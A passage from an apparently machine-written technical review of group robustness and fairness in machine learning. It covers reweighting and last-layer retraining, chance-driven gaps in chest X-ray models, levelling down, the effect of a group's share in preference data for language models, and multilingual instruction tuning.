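If nobody has recorded the groups, a developer can use the model's own mistakes to guess which examples belong to rare cells. Just Train Twice, which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this in two rounds:

1. Train a model for a few passes through the data by ordinary training.
2. Find the training examples it gets wrong.
3. Train a second model with more weight on those examples.

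If the first model relies on backgrounds to classify birds, most of the images it misclassifies will show birds on unusual backgrounds. But its errors will also include mislabelled images, and the second model will give those more weight too.

LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, avoid training the whole network twice by fine-tuning only the last layer of the finished model. They fine-tune it on held-out examples where the finished model disagrees with a version saved early in training. The method needs labels only for these examples, which made up less than 3% of the held-out data and in some cases numbered as few as 20.

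The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The results for Just Train Twice come from earlier papers.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Civil Comments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, balanced labels | 81.9 | 67.2 | 61.4 | 69.2 |
| Just Train Twice | 85.6 | 75.6 | – | 67.5 |
| Last layer, balanced labels | 92.6 | 73.7 | 80.4 | 64.7 |
| Last layer, disagreements | 93.0 | 83.9 | 79.1 | 70.7 |
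| Last layer, balanced groups | 92.4 | 87.0 | 81.8 | 70.8 |

Selecting by disagreement came within about three points of balancing with known groups on every dataset, and was slightly ahead on Waterbirds. Just Train Twice was less reliable, and its CelebA result had a standard deviation of 7.7 points across runs.

As in the experiments of Idrissi and colleagues, comparing balanced labels with balanced groups shows the effect of group composition at fixed label frequencies. With last-layer refitting, switching from balanced labels to balanced groups added 13.3 points on CelebA, 6.1 on MultiNLI and 1.4 on Civil Comments. It made no difference on Waterbirds, but the held-out images there already had equal numbers of land and water backgrounds for each species, so the 92.6% in that column is not evidence that a developer can ignore the groups.

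These methods still need some group labels. LaBonte and colleagues used group labels for half of the validation set to choose the settings for disagreement-based selection, but report that 1% of those labels was enough.

Alloula and colleagues tested how Just Train Twice performs without group labels. On the X-rays with pacemakers, ordinary training had an AUC of 0.740. Just Train Twice reached 0.791 when the researchers chose its settings by the worst combination of pacemaker and label, but only 0.734 when they chose by overall accuracy. Without group labels, it also did worse than ordinary training on the online comments. More detailed labels did not always help. Choosing by pacemaker, sex and label together gave the lowest X-ray AUC, 0.682. The smallest of those eight combinations makes up only 1.25% of the validation data, so the choice may have depended on a few images.

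### Gaps that arise by chance

Small test groups also make it hard to tell whether there is a gap to fix. Suppose a classifier's true sensitivity is 80% in every group. If two groups have 50 positive test cases each, their measured sensitivities will differ by about 6 points on average. With five such groups, the average difference between the highest and the lowest is about 13 points. The gap is usually measured as this difference, which can't be negative, so chance can only raise it when the true gap is zero.

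Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *FRAME*, calculate how large a gap between groups to expect from a perfectly fair model. They assume that every group has the model's overall AUC, simulate test results at the actual group sizes and record the gap each time. They then compare the observed gap with these simulated gaps rather than with zero.

Across 130 combinations of an image model and a chest X-ray finding, the median race gap in AUC was 0.082, while a fair model would have shown a gap of 0.034. The median age gap was 0.066, compared with 0.014 for a fair model. Chance could account for a median of 41% of the race gap and 22% of the age gap. The race gap was significantly larger than expected in 79 of the 130 combinations, and the age gap in 116. For one rare finding, with only 20 positive cases in the smallest racial group, the expected gap of 0.083 was larger than the observed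 gap of 0.077.

The same calculation needs only the group sizes and published results, so it was also applied to 89 gaps from nine earlier studies. Forty of the 53 gaps in sensitivity or false positive rate were larger than chance would explain, compared with only one of the 36 gaps in AUC.

These figures probably understate the role of chance, because the simulations treat every image as independent even when several come from one patient. The paper's later version, *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, resamples patients instead. When the researchers shuffled race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance, treating images as independent still produced a "significant" gap in false positive rate 52% of the time. Resampling patients reduced this to 5%.

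In the revised analysis, AUC differed significantly by race in 40 of 117 models when the researchers pooled data from two hospitals, but in none within either hospital. The racial mix differed between the hospitals, so a difference in performance between hospitals looked like a difference between races. False positive rates at a shared threshold did differ by race within hospitals, in 107 models at one and 54 at the other. A developer could address that by adjusting the thresholds, without changing the training data.

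Like this study's sex comparisons, these tests can miss real gaps. At the first hospital, a race gap in AUC typically had to reach 0.082 to count as significant. *KAISEN* (2026), a procedure for auditing clinical risk models, flags groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. If a test finds no problem in such a group, that may only mean the group had too few patients to reveal one.

### When a gap closes because a group gets worse

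Even a real gap can close because the better-served group, or every group, becomes worse off. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) gives an example with two models. The first detects 50% of positive cases in the worst-served group and 60% in the best-served, while the second detects 65% and 95%. The first model is better by a common measure of fairness, although both groups would be better off with the second.

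Lotfinia and colleagues found a similar pattern in chest X-rays, where group DRO reduced the race gap in AUC by a median of 0.004 but lowered overall AUC by 0.091. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) tested many bias-reduction methods and reports that sensitivity for the advantaged group fell substantially in 25% to 62.5% of tasks, depending on the method, but sensitivity for the disadvantaged group rose substantially in 21.9% to 87.5% of tasks.

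Mittelstadt and colleagues object to levelling down, in which the better-served group loses accuracy and the other group gains nothing. When a developer replaces images of the better-served group B with images of group A in a dataset of fixed size, B may lose accuracy while A gains it. A developer may have good reasons to accept that trade-off. The objection applies if B gets worse and A does not improve.

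Mittelstadt and colleagues propose minimum rates instead of equal ones. For example, a hospital might require at least 80% sensitivity for every group. The model with rates of 50% and 60% falls below that minimum for both groups, while the one with 65% and 95% falls below it for only one. The developer can meet the requirement only by improving results.

New data can improve performance on the weaker group without harming the other. *FairGen* (2026) reports that adding synthetic medical images raised AUC on chest X-rays from 0.71 to 0.74 for men. The original model's AUC for women was 0.76. The synthetic images may have changed more than men's share of the data, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of group proportions.

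Levelling down also occurs outside training data. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) examined a system that Meta introduced under a legal settlement to make the audience for certain ads more even. The system improved results on the settlement's measures but raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities.

### Balancing as a baseline

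Balancing is still a reasonable first choice because it takes little extra computation, and Idrissi and colleagues found it competitive with more complicated methods on the standard benchmarks. In the pacemaker experiments, balanced sampling and group DRO gave similar results when they used the same groups, so the choice of groups mattered more than the choice between these two methods.

Alloula and colleagues cite studies in which more elaborate methods for reducing bias also gave inconsistent results and often failed to beat ordinary training. These include MEDFAIR, a 2023 medical imaging benchmark by Zong, Yang and Hospedales, and *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (2022).

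The FRAME experiments suggest that balancing the groups does little to reduce race gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues applied nine methods, including resampling and reweighting, to features from ten image models. The best method for each combination reduced the race gap in AUC by a median of only 0.005 without losing accuracy. Repeating the pre-training with a different random seed changed the gap more, by 0.012. Balancing the pre-training data by race had no significant effect in any comparison, but pre-training on images with their reports raised AUC for the worst-served group by about 0.05.

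This is good evidence that rebalancing will not help chest X-ray models of this kind much. It is weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the nine methods worked on frozen features and part of the gap they were meant to close was due to chance.

### The burden of collecting more data

Balancing by collecting new data can also burden the people who supply it. If a minority makes up 10% of the population and a developer wants it to supply half of the dataset, each member of the minority is nine times as likely to be asked for data as each member of the majority. This pressure makes it more important to ensure that people consent freely, especially when they are patients who depend on the hospital that is asking. The developer also has to record who belongs to the group. A collection of faces or scans labelled by ethnicity or religion could help someone identify or monitor members of a small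 community, whatever its original purpose.

LaBonte and colleagues mention privacy as one reason group labels can be hard to obtain, and their method reduces the number of labels a developer needs. A developer can also limit the burden by first testing, on the existing data, whether the group's accuracy depends on its share of the data. If it doesn't, there is little reason to ask the group for more.

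## Does the group mix matter when language models are fine-tuned on human preferences or several languages?

Human preference data, which developers use to fine-tune language models, has fixed label frequencies by construction. Each example is a comparison in which a rater chose between two answers to the same prompt, so it always contains one preferred and one rejected answer. Replacing one group's comparisons with another's therefore changes the group mix but not the label frequency. In the Civil Comments data, a similar replacement can change the label frequency because comments about some groups are more often toxic. Researchers who classify images also have to work to hold label frequencies fixed, because groups often have different base rates.

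In preference data, groups can disagree about which answer is right. The criteria for diagnosing fluid around the lungs are the same for men and women, but one rater may prefer a short answer that another rejects. When groups disagree, adding data from one can make a model worse for another, even if both supply plenty of examples.

### How disagreement changes the effect of a group's share

Many developers first train a reward model, which gives each answer a score, and then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

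probability that a rater prefers answer 1 = 1 / (1 + exp(score of answer 2 − score of answer 1))

Training looks for scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the reward model has no information about the rater, the best it can do, even with unlimited data, is match the average preference:

average preference = α · (preference in group A) + (1 − α) · (preference in group B)

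Suppose 90% of group A but only 20% of group B prefer the shorter of two answers. If each group supplies half of the comparisons, 55% of all comparisons favor the shorter answer, so it gets the higher score. The model then agrees with 90% of A's choices and 20% of B's. If A's share falls to a third, only 43% of comparisons favor the shorter answer and the ranking reverses. The model then agrees with 10% of A's choices and 80% of B's.

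Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a more general limit. The distance between the reward model's parameters and those that would suit a given group is at least ε · (1 − α) / (4D), where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and D caps the size of the features that represent an answer. This limit does not depend on the amount of data, so collecting more comparisons in the same proportions cannot remove it, whereas in the scaling model a group with a small share can catch up as the dataset grows.

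### An experiment with simulated raters

Chakraborty and colleagues also varied the ratio of users from two groups with different preferences and trained a single reward model on each mix. They used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. The last column of the table shows the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the training users.

| Majority to minority | Minority's share | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy for majority | Weighted average |
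|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 50% | 70.4% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 33% | 48.8% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 14% | 45.2% | 72.4% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 9% | 42.0% | 71.6% | 68.9% |

The minority's accuracy fell by 22 points when its share dropped from a half to a third, and by only 7 more as its share dropped to 9%. The chest X-ray experiments showed the opposite pattern, with little change at first and a steeper fall at small shares. Disagreement between the groups would produce an early drop, because a ranking can reverse as soon as one group outnumbers the other. Accuracy below 50% also suggests disagreement, since a model that merely lacked data on the minority would be right about half the time.

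A developer who tested the reward model on users mixed in the same proportions as the training data would have missed the problem, because the weighted average is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1.

Of these preference studies, this one comes closest to changing only the group mix, but the amount of data probably changed too. Each group had only 30 training users, so a 10:1 mix can contain at most 33 different users, compared with 60 in the even split. Simulated raters who follow fixed instructions may also disagree more consistently than real people do.

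The researchers then trained language models with these reward models and used GPT-4 to compare the trained models' answers with those of the original model. Across three pairs of groups, the win rate by the minority's standards fell from 52–54% with an even split to 45–46% at 10:1. The win rate by the majority's standards changed by less than one percentage point. Each rate comes from 50 prompts, so its standard error is about seven percentage points, but the minority's rate fell in all three pairs.

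### Giving the model information about the user

If the problem is that one score has to serve users who disagree, a model that can distinguish between users should do better with the same data. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this on a dataset with five types of preference. Two majority types made up 60% and 25% of the users, and three minority types made up 5% each.

| Reward model | Accuracy for minority types | Accuracy for majority types |
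|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personalised | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Personalised, more weight on minority types | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Personalised, then trained further on minority data only | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 74.5% | 78.7% |

Personalisation, or giving the model a learned representation of each user, raised accuracy for the minority types by 38 points without any change in the group mix. Most of their disadvantage therefore came from sharing one set of scores with the majority rather than from a shortage of examples. Two other personalised methods left minority accuracy at 31% and 34%, so the gain depends on the method.

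Further training on minority data raised accuracy by 13 points for the minority types and lowered it by 29 points for the majority types. This step also added training time, so the mix was not the only thing that changed. Reweighting produced a much smaller trade-off, and on a second dataset it improved accuracy for both groups.

PAFO is meant to avoid the trade-off by training a specialist reward model for each group, then training a single model to reproduce each specialist's judgements on that group's comparisons. It needs group labels only during training. These results compare training methods on one fixed mix, so they do not show how accuracy would change if the minority types made up 10% or 20% of users.

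### Weighting groups by their loss

Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses this loss:

loss = −log σ(β · h)

h = log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected))

Here π is the probability the model assigns to an answer, π₀ is that probability before this training began, β is a scaling constant and σ is the function that turns a number into a probability. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one.

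Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, combine this loss with group DRO:

1. Add the rater's group to each prompt, and give each group g a starting weight w_g.
2. Draw a comparison at random, so that each group appears in proportion to its size.
3. Calculate the loss L on that comparison, and multiply the group's weight by exp(s · L · N / N_g). Here s is a small step size, N is the total number of comparisons and N_g is the number from the group.
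4. Rescale the weights so that they add up to one.
5. Adjust the model to reduce L, with the adjustment multiplied by w_g · N / N_g, and return to step 2.

The factor N / N_g cancels the effect of group size. Suppose group A supplies 10% of the comparisons and has a loss of 0.9, group B supplies the rest and has a loss of 0.3, and s is 0.01. In ten draws, A appears once on average, which multiplies its weight by e^0.09. B appears nine times, which multiplies its weight by e^0.03 in total. A gains weight relative to B because its loss is higher.

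Because the prompt names the group, the model can learn different answers for groups that disagree. The group weights then mainly help groups whose answers are hard to learn.

Ramesh and colleagues tested the method on 300 artificial comparisons from two groups. When the groups differed only in size, the method did modestly better than weighting each group by the inverse of its size. When the groups were equal in size but one was harder to learn, inverse-size weighting had no effect, while the new method still lowered the loss of the worse-off group. They acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when groups are balanced and similarly difficult.

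They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small language model, on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of the DPO loss. For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most common choice and the rejected answer was a random other option. The method raised accuracy for the country where the model did worst and narrowed the gap between countries.

The countries' shares ranged from 12% for China to 28% for Japan, but the researchers did not vary them. The number of questions also differed between countries, so the content was not the same for every group. The two countries with the worst results were already behind before the preference training, and the researchers attribute this gap to the original model.

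### Ratings from real people

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. All the raters judged answers from the same pool of 1,761 prompt–answer pairs, mostly about gender. The researchers fine-tuned seven language models separately on each group's ratings, using the same number of ratings from both groups in each comparison.

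Models scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness when trained on ratings from liberals rather than conservatives, or from White rather than Black raters. Training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by about 3.5 points. The method of handling disagreement between raters had a larger effect. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 24 points, and taking a majority vote reduced it by 16.

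These experiments compare only 0% with 100% of a group, so they do not test the mixes in between. Ratings also do not have fixed labels, as comparisons do. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did, so the frequency of each rating probably changed with the group. In addition, GPT-4o-mini scored the models' behaviour, and nobody measured how well each model suited each group. Black raters saw more emotional awareness in the answers than White raters did, so a lower score from GPT-4o-mini does not mean that Black users would be less satisfied.

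Two newer studies did measure fit to particular populations, and both found that targeted fine-tuning can fail to improve the fit or make it worse. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on models fine-tuned towards the five demographic profiles they matched worst. The average change in mismatch across the other 58 profiles was not significant. But in one model, Bielik, the mismatch with one group of older Chinese men more than tripled. The five worst-matched profiles were all American before fine-tuning and all older Chinese people afterwards.

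*Population Fidelity* (2026) reports that fine-tuning for Germany improved the fit to demographic subgroups in 42.5% of comparisons and worsened it in 49.7%. The results for Mexico were similar. Even within Germany, only 18 of 48 comparisons improved after German fine-tuning. Both studies compare models before and after training on new material, so the content and amount of training changed along with the groups.

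None of these studies varies a group's share of real people's preferences in steps while holding the prompts and the number of comparisons fixed. The evidence that a group's share matters in preference data therefore comes mainly from simulated raters.

### Languages as groups

Languages differ from groups of raters because the model can tell the language from the prompt, and the correct solution to a maths problem is the same in Spanish and Swahili. Disagreement between languages should therefore matter much less than disagreement between groups of raters, and accuracy in each language should depend mainly on how much the model can learn from examples in other languages.

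Instruction tuning trains a language model on requests paired with good responses. *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality* (Shaham, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) and *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots* (Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich, 2023) replaced English examples with examples in other languages. *A Post-trainer's Guide to Multilingual Training Data* (Shimabucoro, Üstün and colleagues, 2025) and *English is Not All You Need* (Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues, 2026) kept the amount of English data fixed and added other languages.

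| Study | Models | Total examples | Same content in every mix? | Where gains levelled off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaham and colleagues | PaLM 2 | Fixed at 4,640 | Yes | Most of the gain came from 40 non-English examples |
| Kew and colleagues | Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon | Fixed at 3,200 | No | Two or three languages, with 200 examples of each added one |
| Shimabucoro and colleagues | Aya 23, Llama 3.1 | 10,000 to 30,000 | No | Usually 200–400 examples per added language |
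| Dhaliwal and colleagues | Qwen-3, Gemma-3 | Grows with each language | Yes | High-resource languages levelled off; others kept improving |

The PaLM 2 experiment best isolates the effect of the language mix. Shaham and colleagues translated every example into 11 languages and included each one once in every training set, in only one language. Changing the mix therefore changed the language of some examples but not their content or number. The researchers split between 1% and 100% of the examples evenly among 12 languages, including English, and kept the rest in English.

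Replacing 40 English examples with examples in the other languages, fewer than four per language, substantially improved responses in those languages. In a second experiment, a similarly small change also helped languages that were absent from the fine-tuning data. In 8 of the 12 languages, a model tuned on equal shares of all 12 did as well as or better than a model tuned on that language alone, with a twelfth as many examples in that language. The improvement levelled off early, as it did when women's share of chest X-rays increased, but at a far smaller share.

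In the PaLM 2 experiment, English responses got worse as English examples became scarcer. Dhaliwal and colleagues instead added a second language without removing any English. Although English then made up only half of the examples, its median accuracy rose by 0.9 points on calling software tools and by 3.4 points in maths. The models and tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that the loss in the PaLM 2 experiment came from having fewer English examples, not from English's smaller share. Adding the second language also doubled the dataset, so the gains could come from the extra training as well as from the new language. Dhaliwal and colleagues leave comparisons at a fixed training budget to future work.

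Pre-training affects how much a few fine-tuning examples help. Kew and colleagues used models pre-trained mostly on English, and these models often answered in the wrong language after English-only tuning. Such answers received the lowest score, so part of the gain came from answering in the right language. Responses in languages that were rare in pre-training, such as Icelandic and Hindi, stayed poor in every mix, and many were nonsense. The added conversations were not translations of the ones they replaced, so content changed with the mix.

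Larger models need less multilingual data. Shimabucoro and colleagues found that a 35-billion-weight model did nearly as well in other languages after English-only tuning as after multilingual tuning. The 7-billion-weight model's performance levelled off after about 400 examples per language in summarisation and instruction following, but maths took about 13 times as many. Because the researchers added examples without removing any, each language's share and the total amount of data rose together.

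In newer models that write out their reasoning, the language of the training data also affects which language they reason in. *Isolating the Language Shell* (2026) compares models fine-tuned on the same reasoning in English or in translation. The models trained on English wrote less than 1% of their reasoning in the target language, while those trained on translations wrote more than 70% in it. Accuracy did not clearly differ in some of these conditions, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the effect.

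The way a developer combines the languages matters too. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) compares three methods at a fixed training budget. Models trained on all the languages together reasoned in the prompt's language 95–100% of the time for languages in the training data. Averaging the weights of separately trained models gave higher accuracy but cut that rate to 17–59%. Models trained on English first and other languages afterwards lost some of what they had learned in English.
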